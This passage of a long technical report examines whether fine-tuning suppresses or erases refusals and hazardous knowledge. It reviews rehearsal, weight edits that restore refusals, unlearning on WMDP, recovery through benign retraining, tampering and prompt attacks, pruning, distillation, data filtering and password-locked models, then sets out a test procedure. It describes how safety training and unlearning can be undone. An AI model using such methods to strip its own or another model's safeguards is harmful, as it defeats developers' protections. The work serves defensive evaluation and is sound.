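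The form of the answers could also weaken refusals. A list or a worked calculation begins the task immediately, so training on many of them might teach a model to start answering even when it should refuse. The results for mathematics are evidence against this, though. Of Qi and colleagues' three datasets, school mathematics weakened Llama's refusals the least. In Poppi and Lukas's experiments, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies to 11.0% and 16.6% of harmful prompts in two runs after 100 steps of mathematics, against 19.4% and 31.6% in two runs after general instructions. With so few runs, the size of the difference is uncertain. Neither comparison separates the effect of the mathematical format from that of the content.

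### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

The most direct way to keep refusals is rehearsal, which means adding the original model's own safe replies to harmful requests to the training data for the new task. Poppi and Lukas compared training with and without it. After 100 steps, rehearsal lowered the rate of unsafe replies on their main test from 20.7% to 0.4% for Llama and from 18.5% to 1.9% for Qwen. Rates were much higher on HarmBench, a different set of harmful requests, where rehearsal lowered them from 63.0% to 29.0% for Llama and from 57.7% to 40.7% for Qwen. A developer who used only the main test would greatly overestimate the protection.

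Poppi and Lukas did not use *v* to design rehearsal, but rehearsal still moved the model against *v*, reducing the drift along that direction by about 30% in both models. This independently supports the idea of a pull towards permissive behaviour. However, the drift cannot be the whole explanation, because it fell much less than unsafe replies did on the main test.

A developer can also make a model's refusals more robust before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions and 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained model 2.8%. The retrained model also lost less of its safety in later training on harmless data, but training on data designed to weaken refusals could still undo this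 protection. Its answers to ordinary requests beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, slightly less than the original model's 51.8%.

That result may seem to contradict Ji and colleagues, whose most heavily safety-trained models deteriorated fastest. The difference may be that Ji and colleagues trained their models on more safe replies, whereas Qi and colleagues taught theirs to recover after beginning an unsafe one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the order of training can also matter. Introducing safety examples in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. However, this measures how far into a reply the safeguard lasts, not how well it survives fine-tuning.

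Freezing part of the model takes fewer resources, but it can interfere with learning. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to weaken its refusals. The model then complied with 99.8% of harmful requests when all layers could change, 79.6% with three layers frozen, and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen. But when they froze six layers in another model while teaching it 10,000 new facts, its success rate fell from 62.5% to 51.5%. They do not present freezing as a defence against attackers, who could unfreeze the layers.

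### Bringing refusals back

In Zheng and colleagues' test, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request before training on the ten examples and none afterwards. They also tried to reverse the damage by having the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions, then training the damaged model on those instructions and refusals for ten passes. Its refusal rate rose to about 99%.

Zheng and colleagues say safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, and they find it implausible that ten examples could erase its effect. They call such losses spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps what it has learned but stops applying it to the task. If learning to refuse from scratch took 100,000 examples and relearning took ten, relearning would need 99.99% fewer examples, a savings of 0.9999.

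That calculation overstates the savings, because the experiment had no control model without safety training. Such a model might also refuse nearly everything after ten examples, which would put the savings close to zero. Refusing in a stock phrase is easy to learn, and the pretrained Llama 2 behaved safely once its reply began with an apology. The score also counts only replies to harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would score just as well.

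Zheng and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on factual knowledge. They taught a new model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 other people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Retraining on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, or to 96% when the retraining followed the full course of new training. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so the knowledge must have survived. No comparable held-out test distinguishes surviving refusals from newly learned ones, because almost all refusals look alike.

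It is also possible to restore refusals without further training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, did this for five published medical, legal and financial models. From each starting model they took a refusal direction *r*, based on the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then edited weight matrices in the fine-tuned model:

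*W*′ = *W* + α · *r* · *r*ᵀ · Π · *W*

Here α sets the strength of the edit, and Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests. If *h* is the normal output for some request, the new output is

*h*′ = *h* + (α · *r*ᵀ · Π · *h*) · *r*

The number in brackets should be close to zero for a harmless request and large for a harmful one. A large number pushes the model towards refusing. The table shows the share of harmful requests in each model's own field that succeeded, and the change in the share of 1,000 harmless instructions that the model wrongly refused.

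| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, before | After | Change in false refusals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 28.78% | 11.56% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, legal | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, financial | 8.45% | 7.05% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medical | 20.0% | 5.44% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, financial | 71.83% | 7.04% | +1.3 |

The side effects were small on most tests. The largest was in the financial Gemma, whose score on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell from 91 to 86. Results in long conversations were mixed, and the models did so poorly there to begin with that the changes are hard to interpret. The method needs the starting model and separate settings for each fine-tuned model. It also did not make the financial Llama more resistant to two of the jailbreaks that Chhabra and colleagues tried.

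This repair uses the starting model's refusal direction, which makes it weaker evidence of suppression. When Chhabra and colleagues used the medical Llama's own refusal direction in a simpler version of the edit, one strong jailbreak still succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 4% with the starting model's direction and 31% with no edit. Some of what the repair supplied may therefore have been missing from the fine-tuned model.

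Measurements inside the same model suggest that it lost part of its ability to refuse. At the edited layer, the refusal signal on harmful requests was about a quarter weaker than in the starting model, mainly because earlier layers passed on less of it. The activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, though less well, and later layers could still turn a stronger signal into a refusal. If the model had lost this ability completely, strengthening one direction would probably not have restored refusals so selectively.

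### Two barriers that training can undo

On this evidence, fine-tuning usually suppresses refusals more than it erases them, though some erosion is likely. Most experiments used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, and refusals recovered fastest after deliberate damage, not benign fine-tuning. The conclusion still fits Jain and colleagues' suggestion that safety training may act as a wrapper over abilities that remain intact.

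In the dental product, the habit of answering with billing codes and the inherited refusals may therefore both be fairly shallow changes to how the model responds. Further training can undo either barrier without removing the model's knowledge of chemistry.

The same training could weaken both. A customer who fine-tuned the product on harmless chemistry questions would teach it to give chemistry answers instead of codes. If the model tended to refuse some of those questions, the training could also teach it to refuse less. The customer might have no bad intentions, and a check of the data for harmful content would find nothing wrong.

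The insurer can use the same flexibility to keep the model's refusals, by including examples of them in the training data, or to restore them afterwards. This works only while it controls the final round of training. If a customer then fine-tunes the model, the insurer would have to test the refusals again, and once somebody has downloaded the weights, the insurer can no longer repair that copy.

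## Attempts to remove capabilities on purpose

A model can still have its knowledge of chemistry in its weights even if it answers chemistry questions with billing codes out of habit, or has been trained to stay within one domain or to refuse. Some researchers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge. In most tests, the knowledge came back after a little more training, sometimes on an unrelated subject.

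If training designed to erase a subject usually fails, an insurer that fine-tunes a model for dental work has little reason to think it has erased the model's knowledge of chemistry. This argument is strong for short fine-tuning but much weaker for long training, which can change a model's weights more than unlearning does. Training a fresh model to copy an unlearned one and leaving hazardous text out of pretraining have both come closer to removing capabilities, but they are more expensive.

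### How unlearning works and how WMDP scores it

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set covers what the model should lose, and the retain set covers what it should keep. One simple method, gradient difference, minimises

−(loss on the forget set) + α · (loss on the retain set)

Here α sets the weight of the retain set. The minus sign reverses ordinary training, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set.

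Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations, much as circuit breakers do. It minimises a weighted sum of two quantities:

forget set: ‖*h*′(*x*) − *u*‖²

retain set: ‖*h*′(*x*) − *h*(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) and *h*′(*x*) are the activations for a text *x* before and after unlearning, and *u* points in a random direction. The unlearned model therefore produces meaningless activations for hazardous text and the usual ones for other text.

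*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method under the name CUT, along with a test that many later studies use. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the experts who wrote the questions asked about knowledge that leads to, resembles or is part of hazardous knowledge. Unlearning counts as successful if a model's WMDP score falls towards 25%, the level of guessing, and its score on the general exam MMLU stays about the same.

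Li and colleagues say a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a workable plan, while a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. But a low score supports that conclusion only if the model cannot regain the knowledge. In their tests, neither linear probes nor adversarial prompts recovered it. They were thinking mainly of companies that keep their weights private and can repeat the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model.

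Guessing can also raise a score well above 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together and bases the score on the probability it assigns to each answer.

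Developers still compare new methods by their WMDP and MMLU scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that lowers two models' biology and cybersecurity scores further than RMU does, with slightly higher MMLU scores.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model has lost this fact completely only if its weights would be no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

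*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the true answer, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used a recovery test. They took sets of facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and made Llama 3 with eight billion weights unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. They reported the result as a recovery rate:

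recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The unlearning methods tested were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate after retraining was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. These facts included one set from WMDP and another from MMLU, where the retraining and test questions covered different subjects.

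The recovery rate is somewhat inflated because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the rate would be 88%, but only 80% of the accuracy above guessing would have returned, which is still far from removal.

Stronger unlearning also failed to remove the targeted knowledge. Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so aggressively that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered most of the historical dates it was meant to forget.

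Facts that the model had learned through fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. That is close to the rate from guessing, which would be 31% if the original model scored 80% and guessing scored 25%. Experiments that first teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

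A low recovery rate would not prove removal either, because a model could suppress each fact separately, and retraining on some facts would then not restore the rest. Deeb and Roger built one model that suppressed some birth years while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the suppressed years from 35% to 83%, but they warn that more natural cases might behave differently. Their method also does not suit broad skills such as programming, because retraining on one part of a skill also teaches the other parts.

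### Changed retrieval, intact storage

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for the surviving knowledge inside two models with seven billion weights. They concentrated on the calculation that follows the attention step in each transformer block. Earlier research had described it as a kind of memory:

output = *m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*v*ₙ

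Each value vector *v* is a fixed row of weights that holds information. Its coefficient *m* depends on the input and sets how strongly the model uses that vector. Unlearning could change the vectors, the coefficients or the attention step.

Hong and colleagues made each model unlearn ten well-known concepts, using gradient difference and a form of preference training. They then put parts of the original model back into the unlearned one, a few layers at a time, and measured how far its predictions returned to the original's, with a score of 1 meaning full recovery.

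Restoring the original value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together gave a peak score above 0.9. The unlearned model's own value vectors could evidently still produce nearly the original answers when combined with the original coefficients.

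The restored coefficients came from the original model while it processed the same questions, so they may have contained some of the answer. Someone who had only the unlearned model could not obtain these coefficients. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where unlearning acts than about how easily an outsider could reverse it.

A user may be able to recover unlearned knowledge without access to the model's weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) studies six unlearning methods and three models, and reports that the methods work largely by disrupting a model's attention to the keywords in a question. Emphasising those keywords in the prompt recovered much of the knowledge. The methods tended either to leave knowledge recoverable in this way or to damage the model's general abilities.

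### Biology that returned after mathematics training

Harmless fine-tuning can accidentally recover forgotten facts, just as deliberately retraining a model on some of them can recover others. In 2026 a researcher tested this by fine-tuning six published versions of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each version had unlearned the biology in WMDP by a different method. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions, and the table shows how much of the gap to that score each version closed.

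| Unlearning method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | Share of gap closed | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU, modified (ILU) | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO, modified (ILU) | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
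| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

All six scores rose, although the researcher counted only five as increases, apparently because the modified NPO model wrote incoherent text. The RMU result is the most striking because the model regained almost all of its original biology score after training on school mathematics, which contains no biology, while its MMLU score fell slightly. The gradient difference result is harder to interpret because that model's MMLU score also rose, from the level of guessing to 54.7%. The mathematics training may have repaired a broken model, improving its biology along with everything else.

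A model can choose the correct answer from four options without being able to explain it. The researcher checked the models' explanations mainly after a different intervention, which removed from the activations the direction in which the unlearned and original models differed on hazardous text. This closed 57% of the gap for RMU and 61% for its modified version, while removing random directions did not help. On the questions these two models now got right, their written reasoning supported the answer only 40% and 47% of the time. Otherwise, it either contradicted the answer or failed to support it. The pattern was similar in a smaller check after the mathematics training.

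The recovery was probably stronger than those percentages suggest. Even on questions the two models had answered correctly all along, their reasoning held up in only 63% and 60% of cases, so unlearning had damaged their explanations in general. Reasoning behind the newly correct answers held up about two-thirds to three-quarters as often as reasoning behind the old ones. However, the samples were small, and the project covered only one starting model and one set of harmless data.

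The researcher also tested whether the unlearned models were merely refusing to answer. In the modified RMU model, removing a refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but recovered none of the biology knowledge, so the refusal mechanism was separate from whatever blocked that knowledge. Unlearning can also weaken refusals. The original Llama refused 98% of harmful requests and the IDK-AP version refused none, so a developer who used that method to make a model safer would remove one safeguard while adding another.

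Harmless data can revive forgotten knowledge, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that its similarity to the forgotten text in sentence structure matters more than similarity in topic. Training on text with a similar structure changes the unlearned model's weights in much the same way as training on the forgotten text. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible mathematical account of such recovery, but it applies only to knowledge gained through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

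An insurer that chose an unlearned starting model for safety could therefore undo some of that protection by fine-tuning it on its own dental claims. Nobody seems to have tested this with billing codes, which differ in form from most hazardous text. But a vendor cannot assume that the finished product would score as low on WMDP as the starting model did.

### Cutting out what a narrow product does not need

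Another approach would be to keep the parts of a general model that handle dental claims and delete the rest. This would work if each skill had its own neurons. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines why this approach usually fails.

One experiment used small networks trained on strings of zeros and ones. Each task was to say whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even, and some tasks combined several simpler ones. The training did not encourage the networks to use different neurons for different tasks, and the tasks often shared neurons. One proposed reason is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron has to represent several.

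To decide which neurons to prune, Michaud and colleagues measured how much deleting each one changed the network's loss on the task they wanted to keep:

score of a neuron = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

Researchers deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first. When they had pruned as far as they could without permanently losing the wanted task, a little retraining often brought back part of an unwanted task too. The results varied considerably between networks, and in some, pruning removed the unwanted task.

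Adding a penalty during further training on the wanted task gave cleaner results. The penalty adds up the size of each neuron's weights, √(Σ *w*²), which tends to shrink all the weights of some neurons to zero and concentrate the task in the remaining neurons. After this training and pruning, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted task in the network they examined.

Michaud and colleagues then tried to make small language models that specialise in Python code. Pruning a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights and retraining it on Python took much less data than training a small model from scratch. It also took less data than distillation, in which a new model learns to match the output of an existing one. But pruning randomly chosen parts worked about as well as pruning the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the targeted pruning had not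 found a separate Python section to keep. The researchers did not test what else the pruned models could do, so their result shows that pruning is an efficient way to make a specialised model, but not that the resulting model is safe.

Training a specialised model from scratch would avoid inheriting unwanted skills, but it can fail when a skill depends on simpler ones. In the experiment with ones and zeros, 27 of 40 networks learned a combined task when they also trained on its four simpler parts, while none of the 40 trained only on the combined task learned it within two billion examples. The task is artificial, and Michaud and colleagues point out that many real specialised models do well on narrow data alone. But a model trained only on dental claims might still struggle with a dentist's notes because it never learned ordinary English.

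Pruning has had some success against harmful behaviour. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared pruned and unpruned models after harmless fine-tuning, with higher scores meaning more harmful replies. Pruning lowered the score from 0.300 to 0.036 for a Llama model with eight billion weights, but only from 0.224 to 0.153 for a Qwen model with 32 billion. These scores measure harmful replies, so they do not show whether the pruned models had lost any hazardous knowledge.

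### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Training a model to imitate one that never had a capability is not enough to remove that capability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output on both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, a difference that output tests before this training would not have shown.

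A student that started from random weights and was trained to match the same output learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both students had copied the same behaviour, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from what was already in the bilingual model's weights. An experiment on arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

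In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. During 500 steps of retraining on the unwanted material, the distilled models relearned it far more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained without the material. Distillation worked less well when the unlearned teacher was poor. In arithmetic, the teacher produced by RMU had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for another method, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

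Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and then repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise

When α is 0, the weights do not change, and when α and β are both 1, the network starts again from random weights. Damaging the weights more made the unwanted skill harder to recover, but the model took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning the skill as well as models retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. The method required labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

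The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights and an α of 0.25. The method made the biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to recover, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining. A developer with the original data and more computing power might do better, though nobody has shown this for a large commercial model.

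### Could domain training remove a capability by accident?

The failures of unlearning are some evidence that short fine-tuning does not remove capabilities by accident. If training a model specifically to lose knowledge mostly changes how it retrieves that knowledge, a few hundred steps of training on dental billing codes will probably do no more. Deeb and Roger's most aggressive unlearning also shows that a model can lose much of its general usefulness while keeping the facts a developer wants to remove.

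But unlearning is usually designed to limit changes to the model. Developers choose settings that preserve its other abilities, and the retain set keeps much of the model from changing. Domain training may have no such limits and can run for far longer. Luo and colleagues' bilingual model had nearly lost its French after 1,000 steps of training on English, although nobody had tried to remove it. A failed attempt at removal is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training that changes the weights much more.

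Lee and colleagues' results support this objection, because resistance grew with the amount of damage to the weights. They found that shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. Weight decay in ordinary training also shrinks the weights, but far more slowly. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, the insurer's 940 steps would shrink them by about 1% if nothing counteracted the decay. Lee and colleagues first saw a noticeable benefit for language at an α of 0.2, which shrinks the weights by 20% and adds a little noise. Weight decay alone would take about 22,000 steps to shrink them that much.

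This comparison is rough because training on new data also changes weights in other ways, but it suggests that the insurer's short training run is much closer to light unlearning than to the treatments that removed a skill. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens could be closer to those treatments, and we can't use the failures of unlearning to predict which capabilities would remain after it.

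### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological threats and some without. Their filter searched every document for terms from a blocklist. One version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones, so that the model lost less knowledge of ordinary biology.

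Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a developer who has already trained a model would have to pretrain it again to use filtering, and a company that buys a general model to fine-tune cannot filter its pretraining data.

To test how well the filtering held up, the researchers trained the models on two passes through 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subject. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training for all 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

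A model trained on filtered data can serve as the control because it never learned the knowledge. If an unlearned model recovered the knowledge in 500 steps and a filtered one needed at least 10,000, the unlearned model would have needed at least 95% fewer steps (savings of at least 0.95), which would clearly indicate suppression. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different models and training settings.

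O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, and the filtered models' scores on the hazardous biology questions did not change. Models protected by circuit breakers quickly lost their protection under the same training. The experiment with school mathematics lacked this comparison. If harmless training only made models better at answering multiple-choice questions, the filtered models should have improved too.

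Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is still limited protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors and used 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the pretraining total. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They suggest that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power, given what WMDP cost to make, but they did not measure how much effort that would add.

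The models also had modest abilities. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original biology questions, only four points above the score from always choosing the longest answer. Their stricter versions of the test make this shortcut less effective. Larger models might still work out missing facts from related knowledge that a filter leaves in. Filtering also may not suit every kind of harm. It has not reliably stopped models from producing toxic text, which takes no specialised knowledge.

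Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the passage, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. If the insurer's product could search the web, it might therefore find and use chemistry that it never learned in training.

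## How to test a claim that a specialised model has lost a capability

The insurer can't choose the pretraining data, so it has to test the product itself to support any claim that the product has lost its ability to do chemistry. That claim can range from saying that the model doesn't answer plainly worded chemistry questions to saying that it is no closer to being able to do chemistry than a model that never learned any. How much the insurer needs to show depends on whether people can only prompt the product, can fine-tune it, or can download its weights.

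### Four claims and the access each one suits

| Claim | People it covers | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not do chemistry by default | Users who make ordinary requests | Plain questions |
| It does not do chemistry under varied prompts | Users who can only write prompts but may try hard | Rewording, translation, worked examples, automated searches for prompts |
| Training within a stated budget does not bring chemistry back | Customers who can fine-tune the product | A recovery test |
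| Chemistry is no easier to bring back than in a control model | Anyone with the weights | The same recovery test on both models |

The second claim covers only prompts that don't supply the skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) would allow a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary.

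No tester can fully prove the second claim, because there are too many prompts to try. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. They then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which means changing the model's activations or weights. The table gives scores on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing gets 25%.

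| Unlearning method | By default | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester using only prompts would probably have concluded that the model trained with representation rerouting had lost its biology capability, yet tampering restored nearly all of it. Only the TAR model held up against tampering, but it could barely hold a conversation, and its score for written answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did, so Che and colleagues suggest using it to estimate the worst that future prompts might achieve. By that reasoning, an insurer whose users can only type prompts could still run a recovery test as a margin of safety.

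The fourth claim is stronger than the third only if the task is hard to learn. If a control model learns a piece of chemistry from 100 examples, the dental product could match the control exactly and still fail a test that allows 200 examples.

### Questions that training cannot teach

The questions in a recovery test must be independent, so that learning the training set does not teach the model the held-out answers. A test could ask for the melting points of unrelated compounds, but not for balanced equations, because practice on one equation teaches the method for the next. Deeb and Roger had to remove questions from WMDP because some relied on the same information and others tested skills.

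Another test is to retrain the model on text with the answers removed. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes retraining unlearned models on passages they were meant to forget, with the keywords taken out. After light unlearning, the retrained models produced the missing keywords in over 70% of attempts. Heavier unlearning made the keywords harder to recover.

The number of held-out questions sets the precision. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

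margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 157 held-out questions, as in Deeb and Roger's test, the 95% margin of error is up to 7.8 percentage points. They ran the test twice with different splits, which reduced the margin to about 5.5 points.

### Training settings and controls

A single failed attempt at retraining is weak evidence, because the learning rate may have been wrong. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, each double the one before, for six passes through the data, and kept the best result. They searched more widely with a model designed to resist fine-tuning, and eventually recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Keeping the best of many runs inflates the score a little, so the control model needs the same number of attempts.

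The quality of the training answers also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then trained the models on example answers to recover the skill without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one good example often recovered most of the skill, while MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, took a few hundred. But when the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level with the password, no matter how many examples they used. An insurer that retrained its product on careless chemistry answers could therefore get poor results and wrongly conclude that the model had lost its knowledge of chemistry.

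Testers could also use models of this kind to check the test itself. They know the skill is there, so a procedure that can't unlock it is too weak to support a claim of removal. Passing the check is only a minimum, though, because the amount of data needed for unlocking can vary. Small models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning.

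The tester then plots accuracy on the held-out questions against the number of training examples, say at 0, 10, 50, 200 and 1,000, for the product, the starting model and a control. The best controls are filtered models like O'Brien and colleagues', but few companies have one. An easier check is to repeat the procedure on facts the model cannot have learned. Deeb and Roger did this with the birth years of invented people, and a model with no earlier training on any of them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones. The insurer could use melting points published after its model's training data ended. This check shows whether the training questions reveal the answers to the held-out ones, but not how quickly a model with no knowledge of chemistry would learn the subject.

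For skills that nobody can split cleanly, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the training put into the model:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* · *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i* just before training on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average loss on new ones. Measured in bits, loss is the length of the message needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. Suppose the dental model's losses on 200 chemistry problems add up to 230 bits, and its final average loss on new problems is one bit. It has then absorbed 230 − 200 × 1 = 30 bits. If a control model needs 1,000 problems and absorbs 400 bits to get equally good, most of the dental model's skill was probably there already. The result depends on the training algorithm,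 and the evidence in this paper comes from proofs and toy models.

Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into recovering the capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but calls the right amount an open question because there is always another way to improve a score. If the model is offered through a fine-tuning service, testers can at least start from the number of examples and training steps that the service allows customers. No such limit exists once the weights are public. *TamperBench* (2026) offers shared software that runs fine-tuning and other attacks on a model, then scores both the harmfulness of its replies and its remaining general ability.

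### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the insurer writes 400 four-option questions about unrelated facts in chemistry. It uses 200 for training and holds back the other 200 for testing. Random guessing would score about 25%. On the held-out questions, the starting model scores 70% and the dental product scores 32%. After training on the 200 examples, the dental product scores 66%, while a control model given the same training scores 30%.

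recovered share = (66 − 32) / (70 − 32) ≈ 89%

The margin of error on each score is at most seven points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 66% and 30%. The training also cannot have taught the product many of the answers, because the control scored only five points above guessing after training on the same examples. Fine-tuning on dental claims must therefore have suppressed most of this knowledge.

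The 89% depends somewhat on the choice of ceiling. If the same 200 examples also raise the starting model's score from 70% to 74%, the recovered share falls to 34/42, or about 81%. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by giving the starting model the same retraining before comparing the two models.

Other results would lead elsewhere:

| Product after 200 examples | Control after 200 examples | Recovered share | Conclusion |
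|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 30% | 89% | Mostly suppressed |
| 49% | 30% | 45% | Partly lost |
| 36% | 35% | 11% | Consistent with removal |
| 66% | 64% | 89% | The examples teach the answers |

The third row supports removal, but 200 examples may be too few to reveal any knowledge that remains. The insurer would need to continue training until the control learns the material. If the control reaches 60% after 4,000 examples and the product after 3,800, savings are 0.05, and the insurer has good evidence that the product has lost this knowledge.

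The last row has the same recovered share as the first, but here the control does almost as well, so the retraining may have taught the product everything it gained. Comparing the two models after 10 or 20 examples might still show that the product had a head start. If there were no head start, the fourth claim would hold but add little safety, since 200 examples would teach the chemistry to either model.

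### Errors that change the answer

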